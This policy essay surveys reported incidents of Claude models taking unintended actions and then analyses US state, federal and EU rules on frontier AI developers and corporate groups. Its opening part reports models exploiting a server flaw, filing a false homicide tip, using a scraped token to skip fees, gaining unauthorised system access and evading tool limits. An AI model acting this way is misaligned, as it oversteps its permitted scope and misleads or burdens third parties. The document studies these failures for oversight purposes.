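Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes unwanted behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

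The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had already released. An automated process prompted it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The tip suggested that it had seen someone near the scene who matched a description, although the page contained no description.

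Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and they called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

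Most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened. A review before release would not have helped, because Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since the previous October. The danger came from a new internal task that gave the model access to real websites, and from the lack of a check to catch the result promptly. Ordinary research could create the same problem. In another case that Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

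A more serious incident happened before a release, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the following month and didn't find the incident until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this and three similar cases. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, it was also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

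Anthropic had the evidence in its files for months. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff came across while gathering material to share with METR, the outside testing organisation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

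This resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, because the company had the information but the people responsible for safety did not know it was there. It also supports outside review, since preparing to show the transcripts to METR revealed the missing ones. Neither report describes a team that Anthropic had exempted from its policy. Both are Anthropic's own accounts, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have had fewer incidents to disclose, so they can't show whether Anthropic's internal use is riskier than its competitors'.

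Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also moving its internal AI agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment. Central management makes it harder for a team to run agents that the safety staff cannot see, which would also solve part of T's problem.

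Some models may never reach a launch review. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic covered the model in its public risk report, but a policy that began at release could have missed it.

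Such models may become more common. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

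The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to a reporter about safety may be more worried than their colleagues. The article does not establish how many employees share these views or say that either company has exempted a team from its framework. But if a company kept its most dangerous models internal, a review that started at release would miss them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

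California requires large developers to report on some of the risks of using their models internally. It is less clear how EU law treats unreleased models.

### What a separate team needs to be exempt from

There are good reasons to separate a team from the rest of a company. Rich recalled in *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson* that Johnson, who led Lockheed's Skunk Works, had the credo "be quick, be quiet, be on time". The Skunk Works often lived up to it. Its engineers designed and built the XP-80 in 143 days, and later produced the U-2 spy plane and the F-117, the first stealth bomber. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* attributes its success to small teams and a dislike of bureaucracy, which competitors found difficult to copy. This list of aircraft omits the projects that failed, but a team probably works faster when it doesn't need many approvals to buy a part.

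The need for speed justifies simpler purchasing, fewer meetings and direct access to a senior executive. It could also justify a faster safety review, with a named reviewer who follows the project from the start and can answer questions the same day. It is a poor reason to skip review, especially when a model is about to get access to the internet or to the company's own systems. A reviewer with an afternoon could have questioned ATG's one-second delay and its lack of a second operator.

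Secrecy can strengthen the case for exempting an AI team from ordinary company process, because it can itself reduce risk. Every additional person with access to a model's weights gives a thief another target. This is a reason to keep most employees out, to choose reviewers carefully, and perhaps to have only two or three, who could read the test results and activity logs without being able to copy the weights. The military similarly kept its project offices at Lockheed small.

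The people who build an unusual model may be the only ones who know how to test it, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the work could block something harmless or approve something dangerous. The team should therefore help design the tests and probably run many of them. But because the team has a strong interest in passing, someone outside it should decide whether the results are good enough. That person needs enough technical knowledge to disagree with the team and a job that does not depend on T's leader.

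The drawbacks of this independence are that reviewers take time and some will be too cautious. A company can limit these drawbacks by matching the review to the risk, since a small experiment on an isolated computer needs much less attention than a frontier training run. T's run is twice the usual American compute threshold, so it would be hard to argue that it was too small to matter.

P could therefore let T keep its own reporting line, its closed message channels and a budget approved in advance. P should still require T to tell the safety staff before a run of that size begins, and to test the model before using it for real work inside the company. A reviewer outside T should have access to the logs and the authority to stop the project. If T's leader thinks that one of the usual tests makes no sense for the new model, T can follow Johnson's tenth rule and write down which test it wants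 to skip and why, and the reviewer can refuse.

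## How American frontier AI laws count a corporate group

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally. Under all four, the revenue of a developer's affiliates counts toward whether the developer is large. But the duty to publish a framework falls on the company that trained the model, so a parent that trained nothing itself has no such duty.

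### Three state laws and a federal bill

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They replaced the original provisions with text much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws now have the same compute and revenue thresholds, but that New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

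Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also requires yearly outside audits.

The federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties. It is not yet law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

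| Text | Status | Large developer | When the framework duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 1 January 2028 |
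| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, with affiliates | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later |

The FRONTIER Act has a further tier for "very large" developers, which with their affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same 36 months. These developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate.

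The federal test requires a company to meet both a spending threshold and a revenue threshold. A research company that had raised $3 billion and spent most of it, but sold nothing, would meet only the spending threshold. It would not count as large under the state laws either, unless it had an affiliate with high revenue.

### Who counts as the developer

The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Counsel Stack reproduces California's definitions, and New York and Illinois follow them closely.

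Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer must also publish a framework, include summaries of its risk assessments in the release report, and send the state summaries about internal use.

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, divides the duties in much the same way, but it would require small developers to report more incidents. Any unauthorised access to a model's weights would be reportable, whereas in New York and Illinois theft of the weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury.

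Team T, the unit inside the fictional company P, is the easy case because T is not a legal person, so P is the developer of T's model. P's revenue of $20 billion a year and its $12 billion in AI spending make it large under the state laws and very large under the federal bill. P's framework has to cover T's model even if P never releases it. T's separate reporting line and closed message channels do not change how the laws apply.

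A separate company is more complicated, because it can be a developer in its own right.

### Counting the parent's money

Subsidiary S, which P owns outright, trained its model with 2×10²⁶ operations, so S is a frontier developer. Its own revenue is $5 million, but California also counts the revenue of any affiliate, from any line of business. P's $20 billion puts S over the threshold, so S is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework.

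P's revenue makes S a large developer, but it doesn't make P responsible for S's model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that applies to the "large frontier developer's frontier models". S trained the model, so the natural reading is that it belongs in S's framework. P needs its own framework only because of T. If P closed T and trained nothing else, it would have no framework duty, even though S could still count as large only because of P's revenue.

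S's model probably doesn't also count as P's, even though P owns S and can tell it what to do. The word "developer's" could be read that way, but the laws define a developer by what it trained, and they mention affiliates when they set the revenue test. If legislators had wanted to place a second duty on affiliates here, they would probably have said so. In practice, P could write one framework for both companies and have S adopt it.

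P could also become responsible through its own role in the training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the regulated companies as those that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. If P's engineers ran the training on P's chips and S only held the contract, P would have a hard time denying that it was a developer. If P only approved S's budget, "initiated" fits less well, because the word is probably meant to cover a training run that has started but not finished.

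These definitions resolve some cases that companies' own frameworks leave unclear. California treats Google and Isomorphic Labs as affiliates because both belong to Alphabet, regardless of whether "Google" in Google's framework includes Isomorphic. If Isomorphic trained a frontier model, Alphabet's revenue would make it a large developer, and it would need its own framework. A specialised molecular model would still fall outside the law because it is not a foundation model.

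xAI's framework names xAI LLC and leaves out its owner, SpaceX. If xAI LLC alone trains Grok, that choice fits California's law. Should SpaceX move the training to another subsidiary, that subsidiary would be the developer of the models it trained. A subsidiary that merely received a finished Grok model would not be, because it had trained nothing. Similarly, OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with SB 53, but this can't relieve another OpenAI company of the duty if that company does the training.

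Enforcement also applies to the developer itself, so if S failed to publish a framework, S would be the company in breach. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so affiliates' revenue also determines whether those penalties are available. A small developer that hid a serious incident would be breaking New York's law, but the clause provides no fine for it. The federal bill would allow fines against frontier developers of any size.

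### When an order binds the whole group

The FRONTIER Act does place a duty directly on affiliates in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order its developer to stop training it, releasing it or using it internally. The order would bind the developer, each of its affiliates, and whoever took over their business or property. It would also bind anyone else who knew about it and acted in concert with them.

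If the Secretary suspended T's model and P copied the weights to another company in the group, the order would still apply to the copy, even if the second company fine-tuned it, compressed it or merged it with another model. The order would also apply to a new model that the second company later trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. A violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

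P's revenue and S's size do not matter here. The order binds the affiliates because they are connected to the developer, and it covers the later models because they are connected to the suspended one. The bill's drafters could have written the framework duty the same way, by requiring a developer's framework to cover its affiliates' models, but neither they nor the legislators in New York and Illinois did so.

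The drawbacks of a broad duty on affiliates may explain this. An emergency order is temporary and concerns one dangerous model, whereas a permanent rule would make a parent company publish and enforce safety policy for companies whose technology it might barely understand. It could also leave two companies responsible for the same tests. Placing the duty on the company that trains the model at least gives the work to the people most closely involved with it.

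### The missing words in the federal bill

The California, New York and Illinois definitions of an affiliate all cover control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". In the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, all three parts of the definition require an intermediary. The first part, for example, covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary".

P owns S directly, with no company in between. Read literally, the bill does not treat them as affiliates, so only S's own figures would count toward the size tests. At $5 million a year, S's revenue over 36 months would be about $15 million. This is below the $50 million threshold, so S would not be a large developer however much it spent on AI.

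If P put an empty holding company between itself and S, the two would become affiliates. P's revenue and its $12 billion in AI spending would count, and S would rise two tiers, to very large. The same laboratory under the same ultimate owner could therefore have the lightest or the heaviest duties, depending on whether a shell company sits between them. Many real groups hold their subsidiaries through other companies, so the flaw would not help every group. But a group could remove the intermediate company, perhaps for tax reasons, and unintentionally escape the heavier duties.

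The flaw would also weaken the common-control tests that Ball and Ramakrishnan relied on to catch a developer that split its spending, because a definition that omits directly owned companies would miss the simplest way to split it.

This rule looks like a drafting mistake, since it is hard to see why anyone would want it. The bill shows other signs of hurried editing. It refers several times to "subsection (l) of section 2" for the compute threshold, but section 2 is a numbered list with no subsection (l). The definition of a frontier model is twelfth on that list, and L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The bill's other stray letters match their definitions in the same way. Someone evidently turned a lettered list into a numbered one, and the word "directly" may have been lost in the same edit, although this is a guess.

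The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor of the bill, says the tiers are "measured with affiliates" and mentions no exception for direct subsidiaries. A judge could treat S as an affiliate based on that summary and on courts' usual reluctance to read statutes to produce absurd results. But a judge who read ownership language as narrowly as the Supreme Court did in *Dole*, where only direct ownership counted, might follow the bill's literal wording and count only indirect ownership.

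Regulators could not easily fix the definition of an affiliate. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write rules on matters such as the minimum contents of a framework and which changes to a model are substantial, and could raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. None of these powers clearly includes changing the definition.

The mistake would affect the emergency orders less. S might not be P's affiliate on the literal reading, but if P sent it a suspended model, the order would probably still bind S as a recipient of P's property or as someone acting in concert with P.

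Congress could correct the definition with a few words. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill's 23 July referral to two House committees as the latest action. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had been pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill. But the change he proposed was about containing models. AI bills were moving slowly in the House generally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the floor.

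The mistake would be more serious if the bill passed, because the bill would also override state law. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. S, which California already treats as large, could then lose its state framework duty and gain no federal one. Even with the definition corrected, there might be a temporary gap, because the bill gives large developers a year to publish their federal frameworks but does not delay the override of state law.

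### The results for P's four units

The table shows how each text applies to the fictional group. "Large" means the unit, or P in T's case, must publish a framework and report on internal use. The last two columns differ only in how the federal definition of an affiliate is interpreted.

| Unit | California | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, read literally | FRONTIER Act, if direct control counts |
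|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team T | P is large | P is large | P is very large | P is very large |
| Subsidiary S | Large | Large | Not large | Very large |
| Joint venture J | Large only if an owner "controls" it | Large if an owner controls it, or if the owners count as one person | Not large | Very large if P controls it |
| Spinout X | Probably not large, and perhaps not a developer | Probably not large; more clearly a developer in Illinois | Probably a developer, but not large | The same, unless P's 19% stake comes with control |

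### A venture with two equal owners

J trained its own model with 2×10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier developer under all four texts. Whether it is a large frontier developer depends on the meaning of "control", which none of the texts defines.

If control means the power to direct J's business, neither of its equal owners controls J, because each can only block the other. J would then have no affiliates among its owners, so only its own $5 million would count, and it would not have to publish a framework in any of the three states. If J kept its model for internal use, it would not have to publish a release report either, and its main remaining duty would be to report serious incidents.

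On the broader reading, control includes practical influence, or a large enough block of votes creates a presumption of control. Laster found that many American statutes presume control at 20% or 25%, and P holds 50%. On this reading, both owners are J's affiliates, and P's revenue alone makes J large. P might also have influence beyond its votes, such as the right to appoint J's chief executive or a position as the only supplier of J's chips.

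Regulators in New York and Illinois would have an additional argument, because both states' laws define a person to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The two owners of J run it together, so a regulator could call them a single person that controls J and count the revenue of both. J's lawyers would reply that shareholders who negotiate every decision are not acting in concert, and that the phrase is meant to stop companies from colluding to evade the law. The California law's own list of definitions does not include "person", so a regulator there would have to find another legal basis for the argument.

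The mention of joint ventures also matters when two companies run a project together by contract without forming a company for it. In New York and Illinois, the project itself could be the frontier developer. This is less certain under the federal bill, which uses the word "entity" without defining it.

Under the FRONTIER Act's literal wording J would not be large even if P clearly controlled it, because P holds its half directly.

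### Whose training counts

X's model passes the 10²⁶ threshold only if P's 9×10²⁵ operations count along with X's own 3×10²⁵.

California's count includes the operations used in the original training run and in any later modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The text does not require the same company to have done both. On the most natural reading, P's operations count and X's model is a frontier model. But the sentence could instead cover only a developer improving its own earlier model, in which case X's count starts from zero and the law doesn't apply to X.

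Even if the first reading is right, X might not be a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states define a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. X used 3×10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the required amount, and P stopped after using nine tenths of that amount. In that case, X's model would be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report an incident involving it.

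A regulator could argue that the threshold has its own counting rule, which credits X with the whole 1.2×10²⁶ operations. That reading calls for caution, because if a modifier always inherits the original developer's operations, a student who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for an afternoon becomes a frontier developer. The reference to what "the person has used" seems well suited to excluding that student, but it also excludes X, a specialist laboratory that might have made the model considerably more dangerous.

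The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* drops that reference. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model using computing power that meets the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act uses similar wording. This wording makes it easier to include X, but it also makes the student harder to exclude.

The same problem could arise inside a corporate group. If one subsidiary trained a model with 6×10²⁵ operations and a sister company continued with another 6×10²⁵, the model would be over the threshold but neither company would have used enough compute on its own. The affiliate rule doesn't solve this because it combines revenue, not compute. In New York the two sisters might count as one person acting in concert. In California the regulator would have to argue that the first company's operations count toward the second company's total.

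Even if X is a developer, it is probably not a large one, because P's 19% stake is just under the level at which many statutes presume control. A contract could still give P control, for instance by letting P veto X's research plans or replace X's chief executive, and then P's revenue would make X large in all three states.

The date of the split could matter too. The state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year but set no date for determining which companies are affiliates. Suppose P owned all of X until June 2027 and then sold 81% of it. X would stop being large on the day of the sale if only current affiliates count, but would stay large until the end of 2027 if the affiliates of 2026 count. The federal bill has the same ambiguity over a 36-month window, so P's old ownership could keep X in a higher tier for up to three years if past affiliates count.

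### Who reports internal use

All three state laws require large developers to report to the state on the risks of models they use internally. ZwillGen (2025) lists reporting catastrophic-risk assessments among large developers' duties in California. New York and Illinois require a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule with the authorities. The summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York and to the Emergency Management Agency in Illinois, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report to the under secretary every three months.

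The state duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing could have nothing to send. The framework duty partly makes up for this. In New York and Illinois, a framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around its overseers. OpenAI's governance framework is narrower because it covers internal use only for the risk of a model getting around its overseers. The statutes also require a framework to address misuse by employees.

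P must therefore report on T's model in each of the three states where the law applies. S must report on its own model. J and X do not have to report unless they count as large.

The state laws are harder to apply when a model moves between companies in a group. For example, a subsidiary might train a model, never sell it, and let its parent's programmers use it. The laws define deploying a model as making it available to a "third party", but they don't specify whether the developer's parent counts as one.

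If P is a third party, S has deployed the model. Because S is large, it must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments by the time P's programmers start. If P is not a third party, their work looks like internal use, and S can describe the risks in a confidential summary to the state. A company would usually prefer the second reading. S could also try to argue that P is too close to be a third party but that "internal" means inside S, so P's use is neither deployment nor internal use and S doesn't have to report it at all. Nothing in the laws supports using the corporate boundary in one definition and ignoring it in the other, and a regulator should insist that S choose one of the first two readings.

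An exception covers giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and Illinois extends this to research on the model. The exception would cover P's safety staff if they were testing S's model, but not P's programmers if they were using it to write ordinary software.

Whichever way S reports, it has to assess a risk that arises in P's offices. P has the activity logs and the authority over its programmers, but it did not train the model, and the law requires a large developer to report on the internal use of "its" frontier models. S might need a written agreement with its parent to get the information. If S did all its work in Texas, New York's RAISE Act would apply only once someone deployed or ran the model in New York, and P's New York office might do that without telling S.

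### What regulators would learn about ownership

New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. Under New York's law, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who owned that much of it or its predecessors in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only holders of 50% or more. The FRONTIER Act has similar rules.

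This could be very useful for a private spinout, because the list would include P's 19% of X and also an earlier, larger stake. The developer also has to renew the statement whenever a frontier model changes hands, so if P transferred T's model to S, someone would have to update the record.

But only large developers have to file. If J decides that neither of its owners controls it, it will conclude that it is small and file nothing, so the state won't see the ownership figures that might have led it to disagree. New York's office can make rules to carry out the law. It could define "control", or try to require any company that trains a frontier model to explain in writing why it is not large.

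## Laws that apply only once a model reaches the market

The American laws apply to a company once it starts training a large enough model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company has duties for a general-purpose AI model only if it places the model on the EU market. A laboratory that uses its models only internally may therefore have no such duties, although the Act treats some models as placed on the market even if no customer ever uses them.

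The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Three weeks later the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

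### From training to the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only play chess or predict the weather does not count, however much compute its training used. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

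The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

A model's size alone creates no duties under the EU AI Act. There must also be a provider, meaning a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change these definitions. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act still applies to providers wherever they are based.

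Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that happen before a model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before placing them on the market.

The next question is whether the company's use of the model counts as placing it on the market. Selling access clearly counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use also counts if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. An insurer that used an unreleased model to decide European customers' claims would be an example. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, states that the duties do not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes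 that meet neither condition.

Article 2(6) may exempt even a model in use, because it excludes models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. This exclusion lasts as long as research is the model's sole purpose, whereas the one in Article 2(8) ends when the model reaches the market or enters service.

If no exclusion applies, the duties also cover the period before the model reached the market. The European Commission considers a model's life cycle to begin with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and a provider must manage systemic risk from then on. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate the total before that run starts, so this notice may be due before training ends.

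Two companies could therefore carry out identical training runs but have different duties on the first day, because only one plans to sell its model. If P, the fictional parent company, used a model internally for a year and then decided to sell it, P could test the finished model but could no longer run the checks that should have taken place during training.

### How much internal use counts

The Act is unclear about whether it covers what AI companies call internal deployment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act could cover much internal use.

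His best argument depends on the difference between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with other components such as tools and an interface. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act doesn't use that phrase for models. But under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A model can do little programming or research until someone connects it to files, tools and computers, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, most serious internal use in the EU would bring the model into scope.

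The main difficulty for this reading is that the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes. The exception applies "in any case", so it seems to limit the rule about systems. A court might give it little weight, because recitals can help interpret a law but can't override its articles. But the argument for covering the model relies on the same recital, so it would be odd to ignore the exception. The Commission's position, which covers internal use only when it is essential to a product or affects people's rights, fits the text better.

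Pistillo also points out that if internal general-purpose models were left out, the Act could, oddly, apply to an in-house system built on a narrow model but not to one built on the company's most capable model. This is a reason to read the exception narrowly, though it does not settle what "essential" means.

The word "essential" could cause a lot of trouble. Suppose P's programmers use an unreleased model to write most of the code for a product that P sells in France. P could argue that the model isn't essential, since people could write the code. That argument weakens as P hires fewer programmers and depends more on the model. This can happen gradually, so P might not notice when the model becomes essential.

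### Scientific research and product research

A laboratory inside an AI company may not qualify for the Act's exclusion for scientific research, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the model reaches the market or enters service. The Act defines neither term.

Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He derives two tests, scale and purpose. Studying a model's inner workings would usually pass both, as would training a small model to misbehave, to see whether safety training can correct it. Research meant to make the next commercial model more capable or cheaper to train would fail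 the purpose test.

Pistillo notes that other scholars have compared the AI Act with the EU's data protection regulation, under which scientific research is a broad term that includes technological development and privately funded work. The comparison is sensible, but a court need not accept it. An AI company would prefer the broad definition, but it would still have to show that research was the model's only purpose, which would be difficult if its staff also used the model to write ordinary software.

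### Who is the provider when several companies are involved

When one company develops a model for another, and the second company places it on the market, the European Commission regards the second company as the provider. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.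 The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test.

The guidelines do not cover the case where all the companies belong to one corporate group, but the 2026 amendments suggest that a parent does not become the provider of a subsidiary's model just because both are in the same group. With some exceptions, the amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the system and its model come from the same provider or from providers in the "same undertaking". In EU law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include several companies. The amendments therefore distinguish a provider from the undertaking it belongs to, and use the undertaking only to decide who supervises.

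### The European results for P's four units

Team T is part of P, so P would be the provider of T's model. The model's 2×10²⁶ operations are 20 times the threshold for systemic risk. Whether P has any duties for the model depends on what P does with it.

| Use of T's model | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| T trains and tests it, and nobody else uses it | Outside, as development before the market |
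| P's researchers in California use it to design the next model | Probably outside if the results also stay out of the EU |
| P's programmers in Dublin use it for minor office tasks | Disputed; outside if the exception in recital 97 applies |
| P uses it to run a service sold in the EU, or to screen job applicants there | Inside |

The second case would be less certain if P sent the results to its staff in Dublin, because the Act also covers AI systems outside the EU when people use their output in the EU. Pistillo thinks this could include an in-house research system. California's law avoids these problems because it requires P to assess and report on internal use whether or not P has a product.

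Spinout X took a P model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and added 3×10²⁵, exactly a third of the original. Because the test is *more* than a third, a slightly longer run would have made X the provider of a model with systemic risk. If X could not find out or estimate P's figure, the limit would be about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, and X would have used about nine times that. X's staff came from P and probably know the figure, so X can probably avoid this lower limit. If X had used the same compute to train a new model, it would have reached three times the threshold for systemic risk.

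The one-third test is only an indication, so the Commission could still find that X had changed the model significantly, for example by making it much better at hacking. If the Commission did not find this, P might be the only provider. P would be the provider of the original model if it handed the model to X in the EU. If the handover took place in America and X then sold a system containing the model in the EU, P would still normally be the provider. But if P had clearly forbidden use in the EU, which a sentence in the transfer contract could do, X would be the provider instead.

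Making P the provider would solve only part of the problem, because a provider's duties cover later development only if the provider does it or someone else does it on the provider's behalf. X works for itself, so the final quarter of the training might fall outside every risk assessment.

The EU rules are simpler than the American ones for subsidiary S and joint venture J because the EU duties for systemic risk do not depend on revenue. If S or J sells its model in Europe under its own name, it is the provider whether or not P controls it, and J's $5 million in revenue makes no difference.

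S's separate legal status could even bring a model into scope. Suppose S never sells its model but lets P's programmers in Dublin use it. Under the guidelines, the first supply of a model to another "actor" on the EU market counts as placing it on the market, with no exception there for sister companies. Recital 97 exempts the internal use of "an own model", but S's model may not be P's own. S could argue that sharing a model within a group is internal use, and that there is no market between a parent and a company it wholly owns. If that argument failed, P would have been better off training the model in Team T.

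### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers much of what happens before release. As quoted by Pistillo, it requires signatories to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life cycle and go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they find the risk acceptable. They must also tell the AI Office how they have used the model, including whether they used it to develop or test other models.

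METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put this into practice. Its fictional developer runs quick tests each time a model's effective compute doubles, and also before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for important internal operations. It must do the full assessment before the model reaches the market. These details are METR's suggestions, but a developer that followed them would have tested T's model several times before T's colleagues could use it.

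The Code's requirements for unreleased models probably have the same limit as the Act. Companies sign the Code to show that they meet their legal duties as providers, so it does not clearly govern a model they never intend to place on the market.

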